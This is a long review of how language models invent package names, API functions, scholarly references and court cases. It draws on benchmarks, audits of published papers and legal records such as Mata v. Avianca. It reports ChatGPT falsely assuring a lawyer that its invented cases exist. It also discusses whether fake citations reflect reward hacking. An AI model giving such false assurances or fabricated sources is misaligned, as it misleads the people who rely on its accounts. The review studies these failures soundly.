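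The rest of the data has a similar problem. The ten most frequent "invented" crates all match real Rust modules or types, and five start with a stray "t", which looks like a parsing error. The team also found that a third of the remaining names lacked a hyphen that the nearest real crate has, and concluded that models confuse two naming conventions. But all four of its examples are lower-case versions of real Rust types, such as `HttpResponse` and `TokenTree`. Errors in the checker could also explain why size and temperature seemed not to matter.

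Slopsquatters also have less opportunity in Rust, because mentioning a crate in the code doesn't download it. The programmer must list it in a separate file called `Cargo.toml`.

### Invented functions and parameters

An *API* is the set of functions that a library or service offers to other programs. A model can name a real library and then call a function that it doesn't have. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured how this depends on the number of times a function appears in public code. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 Python tasks, each of which requires one call to a cloud service from Amazon or Microsoft. A call is valid if the function exists and accepts the arguments. The table shows the share of valid calls:

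| Model | Over 100 appearances | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% |

These models are now old, but their results match what the theories of rare names predict. All three, even the smallest, do well on common functions but badly on rare ones. GPT-4o solved 90% of the problems in HumanEval, a general programming test, so poor programming ability can't explain its results on rare functions. About 53% of its failures on rare functions were calls to functions that don't exist. Another 34% used the right function with the wrong arguments, and the rest called a real function that does something else.

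The invented names in the examples follow naming conventions. One task asked for the latest upgrade details of a deployment. The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`, but CodeGemma-7B called `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which restates the request in the style of Microsoft's function names. In another task, the same model used a common Amazon function but gave it an argument called `LifecycleHookToken`. The real argument is `LifecycleActionToken`, though the function also has one called `LifecycleHookName`.

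More recent studies don't break their results down by frequency. The closest measurement comes from Dasu and colleagues' solvable control requests, where about 3% of answers installed, imported or called a package or function that doesn't exist. In one answer, MiniMax-M3 called `shutdownNow` on a Java `BlockingQueue`, but that method belongs to `ExecutorService`, which programmers often use alongside queues.

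Models can also find it hard to spot invented functions. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) tested how well a model could check code that two other models had updated for a changed API. The checking model missed eight invented elements in each model's code, and half of the cases it flagged in one of the two sets were actually valid.

### What the programmer notices

When a package doesn't exist, `pip` or `npm` stops with an error that names it. The programmer learns of the problem before any code runs, and a coding agent that runs the command itself can pass the error back to the model. Once someone registers the name, the error no longer appears. Invented packages are therefore the most obvious of these errors but also the only ones an outsider can turn into an attack, because making an invented function work would require changing the library it supposedly belongs to.

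Calling an invented function usually causes an error. In Java or Rust, the compiler rejects the program. Python and JavaScript generally report the problem only when the program reaches the call, so an invented function in code that handles a rare failure can go unnoticed for months.

An invented option may never cause an error, because some functions ignore options they don't recognise. In JavaScript, for example, `fetch(url, {timeout: 5000})` looks like a web request that gives up after five seconds. The popular library axios does have a `timeout` option, but the built-in `fetch` function doesn't, and it ignores the setting. The code passes every test in which the server responds, but may hang when a server doesn't. None of these studies measured how often models invent options that the software ignores.

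A program can also run without errors when the invented name appears only in a comment or in the accompanying explanation. Dasu and colleagues found this in 18% of the hallucinated answers to requests for plausible but nonexistent packages and features. The model had written ordinary code with real packages, so a registry check won't find anything wrong, but the code doesn't do what the explanation describes.

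## Scholarly references that do not exist

A package name is a single string that either is or isn't in the registry. A scholarly reference has several parts, and every part can look right, or even be real, when no such work exists. Some researchers ask models for references and count the fakes. Others look for fakes in published papers, where the authors had a chance to remove them.

### How a fake reference uses real parts

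Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a code that the publisher registers so that a link to the article keeps working. In a feature for *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, took apart a fake reference that has one:

| Part | In the reference | What is real or plausible about it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, Abel and Weisz | Schleider studies single-session interventions for teenagers, and has published with the other two |
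| Title | "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | Titles of real papers by these authors share some of its words |
| Journal | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | The journal exists |
| Year, volume and pages | 2022, volume 18, pages 351–378 | The volume fits the year, and the pages fit the volume |
| DOI | Begins 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy | The journal's real DOIs begin the same way, but this one leads nowhere |

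A made-up reference can also combine parts of different real papers. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for articles on a method of ranking customers by their purchases. One of the references it gave had some of its authors from one real paper, the start of its title from a second and its journal from a third.

A working identifier doesn't make a reference real either. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, found 100 nonexistent references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted them by type. About a third had an identifier or link that leads to a different, real paper, so a reader who clicks on it may not notice that the title is wrong. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 as total fabrications with no real parts, but this overstates how much the models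 made up, since one of the examples names a real journal, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, as the place of publication.

Models also sometimes give a real title with the wrong authors. This is a citation error rather than an invented name, because a search for the title still finds the paper.

### Asking models for references

According to Niimi, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated.

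In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 newer models for lists of 10 to 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 references they could extract, 50.3% had titles that matched no real work. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.8% and GPT-5 at 50.9%. GPT-5's rate is nearly three times GPT-4's in 2023, but the two tests used different subjects and requests, so this doesn't mean that models got worse. Switching on web search made no consistent difference, though the team did this through a third-party service that may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

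The most recent test covers models released up to May 2026. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. A paper did not have to support the passage to count as real, yet 55.4% of the 24,518 responses gave a title that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

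Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and had a rate of 13.0%. Small models did worst. Ministral 3B invented 98.4% of its references, and for every developer with several model sizes in the test, the smallest model named the fewest real papers.

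Naming a real paper didn't mean describing it correctly:

| Model | Responses naming a real paper with a working identifier | Of those, responses with the right authors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Across all 26 models, these references had the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but the right list of authors only 51.7% of the time. Most of the wrong lists began with the real first author, followed by invented co-authors. Models therefore seem to fill in details they lack about a real paper the same way they make up whole references.

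Systems that search the web still invent some sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses such systems cited had probably never existed.

### How the request affects the rate

Strict citation requirements may lead models to invent more references. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. Those written without such requirements more often made unsupported claims. Thirty-six documents are too few to measure the effect precisely.

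*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which four models answered 144 research questions with references. When the prompt limited the years of publication, the share of references that the researchers could verify fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Yet no more than 2.6% of any model's references had a date outside the permitted years. The models could follow a rule about the form of a reference much more easily than they could find real papers that satisfied it.

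The date limit may not be the whole cause. Every permitted period ended in 2025, so the prompts also pushed the models towards recent papers, which they had seen least. Other demands did not hurt the best model, Claude Sonnet. Its share of verified references rose to 47.5% when the prompt asked for a literature survey with eight references instead of a paragraph with five. The absolute figures are uncertain, because the software could neither confirm nor rule out about half of the references. The team checked 35 of these by hand and found 16 were fabricated.

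Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. The rate of fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

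One explanation is reward hacking, in which training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources. Naboulsi expected that, if this were the cause, post-training would raise fabrication most on the questions where models have the most incentive to fabricate, but it did not. A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model asked for citations supplies them whether or not it has learned any relevant ones. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven.

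### Obscure subjects and seldom-cited papers

The rate also depends on the subject. In Xu and colleagues' test, the average across models ranged from 28.8% for research on language processing to 80.2% for research on digital libraries. Fakes were also more common among references with recent dates, making up 98.75% of those dated 2025 compared with 27.6% of those dated 2000. Most of the models' training data probably ended before most papers from 2025 appeared.

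Niimi looked at individual papers, using citation counts as a rough measure of how often each one appears in training text. GPT-4.1 supplied 100 references on 20 topics in computer science. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). According to the fitted line, the similarity between the model's version and the true record rose by about 0.2, on a scale that ends at 1, for every tenfold increase in citations. The model began to shift from guesswork to recall at around 90 citations, and reproduced records almost perfectly from about 1,250. These thresholds apply to how accurately the model recalls real papers and don't show when it will invent one, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citation count.

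Titles and first authors became accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals did so only at about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citations, and Niimi concludes that models guess the year from when the topic was popular. However, the prompt asked for recent papers and gave 2023 as the year in its sample record. All four published examples of errors are papers from 2022 or earlier that the model dated to 2023, so it may have copied the sample. Topaz and colleagues' finding that models usually get the year right makes copying more likely.

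These results fit Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references because they lack the capacity to memorize the papers they were trained on. GPT-4.1 got details wrong even for papers with hundreds of citations, which had very probably appeared many times in its training text.

Unlike fake package names, fake references seldom recur. A likely reason is that a title has many more words than a package name, so there are many more plausible ways to complete it. Xu and colleagues measured how often a reference came up again in repeated runs. The highest average score for any model was 0.58 for real references and 0.23 for invented ones. The references that recurred most were famous papers.

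### Counting fakes in published papers

These tests show what models write when asked, but authors can check a reference before they publish it. Fake references were still rare in papers from 2023. In *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026) found eight among 127,063 references in that year's papers.

The largest audit so far covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. For each reference, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked only whether the title exists, in three steps:

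1. Search for the title in an index built from two large bibliographic databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. Use a language model to discard references to non-academic sources and to repair titles that the software had extracted badly, then search again. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. Look up the rest on Google Scholar. Accept a title if there is a clear match, or if several papers cite a work with that title.

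Some references remain unmatched for ordinary reasons, such as formatting problems or works that no database lists. Their share was fairly stable until late 2022, so the team used it as a baseline and attributed any later excess to language models. Suppose 0.5% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 0.8% in some later month. The excess is 0.3 percentage points, or 3,000 in every million references. The method estimates how many references are fake but doesn't identify which ones.

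The excess grew fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025, the last month of data, it had reached these levels:

| Archive | Contents | Excess share of references | Estimated fakes that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
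| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team estimates that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued until December. Most of these are in PubMed Central, where the team extrapolated from a random 10% of papers.

Language models are the most likely main cause of the excess, because rates were higher in arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more of these signs. The excess could still have other causes, such as authors citing more works that databases don't list. The fakes were also spread widely, with most of the growth coming from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched, as we would expect if authors accept a few suggestions without checking them.

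Some papers contained invalid references before ChatGPT, so recent rates need to be compared with a baseline. Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences and found at least one invalid reference in 1.61% of papers from 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% from 2020 to 2024. The earlier average is more than half the 2025 rate. One paper from 2022 cites a conference talk called "Heimdallr" that is not in the conference's proceedings.

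### Whom the fakes credit

Zhao and colleagues also compared the authors listed in invented references with those listed in real references from the same month and field. Since they couldn't tell which unmatched references were invented, they gave each one a probability of having been invented, based on its month, and used these probabilities in a regression.

Authors listed in invented references on arXiv were 22.2% less likely to match any real researcher. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable real references, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a male name. Models probably fall back on prominent researchers' names because they appear more often in training text. The same preference may affect real references, because the valid references in papers that also contained fakes leaned towards prominent authors too.

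In other ways, invented references don't look like real ones. They list fewer authors, although research teams have been growing. Their author order is also less realistic. In many sciences, the last author is usually a senior researcher who led the project, and so has a longer record than the first author. This pattern was 12 percentage points less common in invented references.

Models therefore reproduce only some conventions of authorship. They are good at those visible in a single reference, such as the order of its parts or the first half of a DOI. The convention about the last author is harder to learn, because a reference doesn't show who is senior. To follow it, a model would need to know about each person's career, and the tests suggest that models often don't even know who a paper's co-authors are. Statistical checks of author lists might therefore help identify batches of fakes,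 but a difference of 12 points is too small to expose a single fake.

### Why the *Lancet* audit found far fewer

Topaz also led an audit published in *The Lancet* in 2026. The team checked 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central's open-access collection. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fake reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

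Both audits found a steep rise in fake references, but their totals differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many fakes in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone as the *Lancet* audit found in total. They estimated that 0.27% of references were fake, which is roughly 1,390 fakes per 10,000 papers at about 51 references per paper. The *Lancet* audit's rate at the end of 2025 was 51 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times lower.

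Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team could check. The *Lancet* audit used a reference's identifier to look up a record, then compared that record with the reference. It could do this for 97.1 million of 126 million references. It would have missed a fake with no identifier, or with a dead DOI like the one in the *Nature* example. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) makes this point and argues that the most blatant fakes are probably among the references the audit left out.

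The teams also set different standards of proof. Topaz's team used several filters to remove false alarms, and 91% of the references its system labelled as fabricated were fabricated. That figure doesn't measure how many fakes the filters removed by mistake. Zhao and colleagues counted all unmatched references above the baseline, including any increase that had nothing to do with AI. The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' as a broader but less certain estimate.

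A third count suggests that the *Lancet* audit missed many cases. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature* and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference that apparently didn't exist. That is about 1.6% of the whole sample, or about seven times the *Lancet* audit's rate for the same year, even though nobody checked the other publications by hand. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because this sample covered all subjects and included books.

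### Fake records in databases

Zhao and colleagues estimated that most of the fake references on arXiv had passed moderation, and once a paper is public, other people and programs can copy its references. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, so a fake can get its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of entries with no real publication behind them has grown steeply since 2024. Copying also weakens their method, because its last step accepts any title that several papers cite as real.

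Wrong titles can spread like this without AI. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cite a real paper on a technique called AugMix under a title it never had. According to Google Scholar, 220 works cite that title. The team traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers.

Models could in turn learn fakes from published papers. Ansari found that one of the fake references at NeurIPS had already appeared in an early version of another paper, and concluded that a model had learned it in training. But the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves, or two models could have made up the same reference. Topaz and colleagues' test suggests that models rarely repeat known fakes, so most fakes so far seem to be new inventions. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was one the team had already identified as fabricated, and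 the models' answers bore little resemblance to it.

Invented researchers have entered repositories as well. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models to make up fictional experts and found that each model family tended to reuse particular names. Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of requests for one expert, and paired her with "Marcus Chen" in 23% of requests for two. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" 93% of the time, often with "Lena Petrova", while GPT models often used "Elara Voss", with no regular partner. Later Claude models used these names much less. Because the experts were meant to be fictional, the models weren't presenting them as real.

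On Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records of papers from two nonexistent journals. The records give publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but timestamps at DataCite, the organisation that registers Zenodo's DOIs, show that 99% of them date from March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, with 77 papers. The team searched for the journals rather than her name, but it had chosen those journals because they appeared in its collection of papers by authors with names like hers, which weakens her rank as evidence. The false dates are stronger evidence that someone uploaded the records to deceive.

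The names also appear on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers. One profile lists 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to medical imaging, and at least one of them has both Vasquez and Thorne as co-authors.

The Zenodo records are harder to detect than ordinary fake references because their DOIs work. A program that checks only whether a DOI leads somewhere would accept all 1,655. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of them, but any database that imports records from DataCite could add them automatically.

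## Court cases that do not exist

Few readers look up every reference in a paper, so fake ones can go unnoticed. In a lawsuit, the opposing side has a reason to look up each case a lawyer cites, and judges often explain in writing what they found. Court records therefore describe many invented cases in detail, though only those that somebody noticed.

### The parts of a case citation

ChatGPT invented this citation in 2023: *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). It has six parts:

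| Part | Here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Varghese, China Southern Airlines | The two sides of the dispute |
| Volume | 925 | The volume of the reporter |
| Reporter | F.3d | The third series of the *Federal Reporter* |
| Page | 1339 | The page on which the decision starts |
| Court | 11th Cir. | The federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia |
| Year | 2019 | The year of the decision |

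Some parts of a case citation narrow down others. As Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Legal Fictions*, the *U.S. Reports* contain only Supreme Court decisions, while the *Federal Reporter* covers 13 appeals courts and the *Federal Supplement* covers 94 trial courts. Volumes come out in order, so the volume number indicates the approximate year. A fake citation can therefore have a reporter that fits the court and a volume that fits the year.

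The volume, reporter and page are enough to find a decision, much as a DOI is enough to find an article. Unlike a made-up DOI, which often leads nowhere, a made-up case citation usually leads to some other case, because decisions fill nearly every page of a reporter. Page 1339 of volume 925 falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, which a different appeals court decided in 2019. Anyone checking a citation therefore has to compare the case names as well as confirm that the page exists.

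### *Mata v. Avianca*

The *Varghese* citation comes from a lawsuit that Roberto Mata brought against the airline Avianca in 2022 over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca argued that Mata had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted cases showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel reconstructed how one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT. Schwartz first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it answered in general terms without citing any cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, it responded with invented ones. This resembles Naboulsi's finding that asking for citations makes post-trained models fabricate more.

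Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them, and Castel ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz searched for *Varghese* and could not find it, yet the lawyers filed excerpts of it and other "decisions" that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial databases of US law. It also said the other cases were real. ChatGPT produced these answers the same way it had produced the citations, without looking anything up, so they were no better evidence that the cases existed.

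Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after learning that nobody could find them. He imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

### What the invented citations pointed to

The order also records what is really printed at nine of the invented citations. The lawyers had filed three of these cases as decisions, and the fake *Varghese* opinion cited the other six. Here are six of the nine:

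| Invented case | Volume and page | Court and year given | Real case on that page | Real court and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern | 925 F.3d 1339 | 11th Cir. 2019 | J.D. v. Azar | D.C. Cir. 2019 |
| Miller v. United Airlines | 174 F.3d 366 | 2d Cir. 1999 | Greenleaf v. Garlock | 3d Cir. 1999 |
| Petersen v. Iran Air | 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 | D.D.C. 2012 | United States v. ISS Marine | D.D.C. 2012 |
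| Holliday v. Atl. Capital | 738 F.2d 1153 | 11th Cir. 1984 | Gibbs v. Maxwell House | 11th Cir. 1984 |
| Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines | 516 F.3d 1237 | 11th Cir. 2008 | Miccosukee Tribe v. United States | 11th Cir. 2008 |
| In re BDC 56 | 330 B.R. 466 | Bankr. D.N.H. 2005 | In re 652 West 160th | Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005 |

Castel gives the year of the real decision for eight of the nine, and all eight years match the invented citations. The court matches in five of the nine. ChatGPT had evidently learned which volumes belong to which years, and sometimes more. *Petersen* and *Holliday* match a real decision in everything except the name. ChatGPT may have memorized those two citations and attached the wrong names, or the page number it made up may have happened to be the first page of a decision.

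The *Zicherman* and *BDC 56* citations mix real and invented details in a different way. The real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, and the real *In re BDC 56* is at 330 F.3d 111. ChatGPT kept each case's name and volume number but changed the reporter, page, court and year.

The opinions were much less convincing than the citations. *Varghese* begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns into a claim by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight from Bangkok. The plaintiff's bankruptcy changes from one type to another without explanation, and the opinion stops before reaching a conclusion. *Miller* applies a treaty on international flights to a crash between Denver and Colorado Springs. *Petersen* confuses the District of Columbia with Washington State and cites itself as precedent. ChatGPT had reproduced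 the look of a judgment but could not keep the facts consistent between paragraphs. Today's models are far more consistent, so their fake opinions would be harder to spot just by reading.

### Asking models about real cases

Dahl and colleagues then ran the first large test of what models know about case law. They drew 5,000 random cases from each of the three levels of federal court and asked four models up to 14 kinds of question about them. The easiest questions asked whether a case exists and which court decided it. Harder ones asked for a quotation from the decision or an earlier case it cites, and the hardest asked for the decision's central holding. The team could check nine kinds of answer against existing records. For the other five, they asked each question twice and counted an error only when the two answers contradicted each other, which gives a minimum error rate.

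On the nine checkable kinds, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These models are long out of date, and most of the errors were wrong facts about real cases rather than invented names. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on trial court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, they did better on more prominent ones, and for three of the four models errors fell steeply above the 90th percentile of prominence. Errors were more common for the oldest and newest decisions than for those from 1953 to 1969.

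Naming conventions explain some of the difference in error rates between courts. Given a case's name and citation, GPT-4 always identified the court correctly for Supreme Court cases, because "U.S." in the citation indicates that court. It named the wrong court for 49% of appeals cases, where the case reporter in the citation leaves 13 possible courts, and for 83% of trial-court cases, where it leaves 94.

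The question closest to inventing a citation gave the name of a real case and asked for its volume, reporter and page. These are GPT-4's results when the prompt included three worked examples. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Level of court | Wrong citation | Declined to answer | Wrong, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 68.9% | 17.5% | 84% |
| Appeals courts | 46.8% | 52.7% | 99% |
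| Trial courts | 27.0% | 72.9% | over 99% |

GPT-4 declined to answer most often on trial courts, which is the only reason it appears to do best there. When it did answer about a lower court, it almost never gave the right citation.

Dahl and colleagues made up cases such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether they existed. GPT-3.5 accepted between 66% and 97% of them as real, depending on the court, while GPT-4 accepted at most 7%. Dahl and colleagues attribute GPT-4's result to a habit of denying that any case exists. But GPT-4 accepted about 80% of the real cases when it was given no worked examples, which suggests it had no such habit. The fakes may have been easy to spot, however, if many had names like "SolarFlare Technologies".

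### Newer tests

A lawyer who asks a model for a draft usually lets it choose which cases to cite. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT released between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the volume and page. The hallucination rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.23% for the mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

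These rates are far below those Dahl and colleagues found, probably because a model that chooses its own cases can choose ones it knows. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times by other decisions. It isn't clear why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o. Newer models cite less famous cases, but the most obscure citations came from versions of GPT-4o, so obscurity alone doesn't explain the difference.

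Even a rate of 6.57% is a serious problem in a long document. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation, compared with 12% at GPT-4o's best rate. Newer models also put more citations in each document.

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) set a harder task in *LegalCiteBench*. They gave 21 models, which had no search tools, the facts behind 1,000 real decisions and asked them to list the cases that the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. A relevant real case scored nothing if the court had not cited it, so the score does not measure how many citations were fake. Failed answers nearly always named specific cases instead of admitting uncertainty, but the prompt had told the models to list cases directly. In a follow-up, an instruction not to guess made Llama 3.1 8B withhold citations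 37% of the time and Mistral 7B only 2% of the time, but neither became more accurate.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are better at checking citations than at producing them, but the scores are weak evidence for this. In one checking task, a model had to say whether a paragraph contained a wrong volume, page or reporter. A model that always reported an error but never gave the right correction would have scored 40 out of 100. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. Models scored higher on a task about whether a case supports a legal principle, but in the published example the question includes the name of the right case, so a model could answer by reading carefully.

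### Nonexistent, misquoted and misread cases

Lawyers and journalists often use "fake citation" for several different errors. Liu and colleagues separate five, with examples from court filings for most of them:

- *No such case.* A plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no decision.
- *Mismatched name.* The name belongs to one real case and the volume and page to another.
- *Wrong page.* The case is right, but the quoted or cited passage is on a different page.
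- *False quotation.* A filing quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision, but the words are not in it.
- *Misrepresented holding.* A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania case, for a rule about defamation that it does not contain.

A case counts as an invented name if it matches no decision. A mismatched case also counts if a search for its name finds nothing, or finds only a case on another subject from a different court. The other errors involve real cases.

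Where researchers draw this line affects their counts. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, records whether material was fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented or outdated. Its entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Those numbers match Castel's order exactly if *Zicherman* and *BDC 56* count as misrepresented because real cases with those names exist. But there is no 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision in *Zicherman* and no 2005 New Hampshire bankruptcy decision in *BDC 56*, so both cited decisions are invented and the total number of fabricated cases is twelve.

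A single filing often contains several kinds of error. In January 2026, for example, Charlotin recorded a lawyer's brief in a social security case with three fabricated cases, five false quotations and six misrepresentations. Other entries from that month involve false quotations from real cases but no fabricated cases. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in a public tracker, probably Charlotin's database, involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

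Demir also tested how readily models attach the wrong holding to a real case. Each question showed a passage citing a case, but not the cited decision itself. From that context, the model had to pick the holding that the court had cited the case for, or answer "none of these". When the right holding was not among the options, six language models still picked a wrong one between 38% and 86% of the time. This resembles inventing a name, since the models usually chose a holding that fitted the context instead of answering "none of these". Checking that the case exists cannot catch this error, because the case is real.

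### How many cases courts have found

Charlotin's page listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on material that AI made up, but the page also lists some decisions in which AI use was only alleged.

The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 entries. People representing themselves were responsible in 885 of these (59%) and lawyers in 587 (39%); one entry is counted in both groups. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October.

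In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases, and about half of those involved ChatGPT. The rest included legal research products, which retrieve real decisions but can still produce errors.

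In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched published Canadian decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 and found at least 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions. Of these decisions, 7 were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. People representing themselves had submitted the fakes in 87 of the 111 (78%). The true number of fakes is probably higher, because 54 of the decisions mention fictitious cases without identifying them.

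### Why these counts are not error rates

These counts can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. A fake case is counted only if the person filing it doesn't notice it's fake, someone else does, the judge writes about it and a researcher finds the decision. A change at any of these stages changes the count.

Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 2% of them contain an invented case, and one in ten of those leads to a court decision that discusses the error. That gives 20 decisions. If people file 100,000 such documents a few years later, 1% contain an invented case, and one in five of those leads to a decision, there will be 200 decisions, ten times as many, even though the error rate has halved.

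Something like this has probably happened. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1's rate in late 2025 was about a quarter of GPT-3.5's rate two years earlier. Over the same period, the yearly number of database entries involving US lawyers rose about fiftyfold.

Not every nonexistent case can be attributed to AI. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation that a court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009. In 29 of the 111 Canadian decisions, the court did not establish where the fakes had come from.

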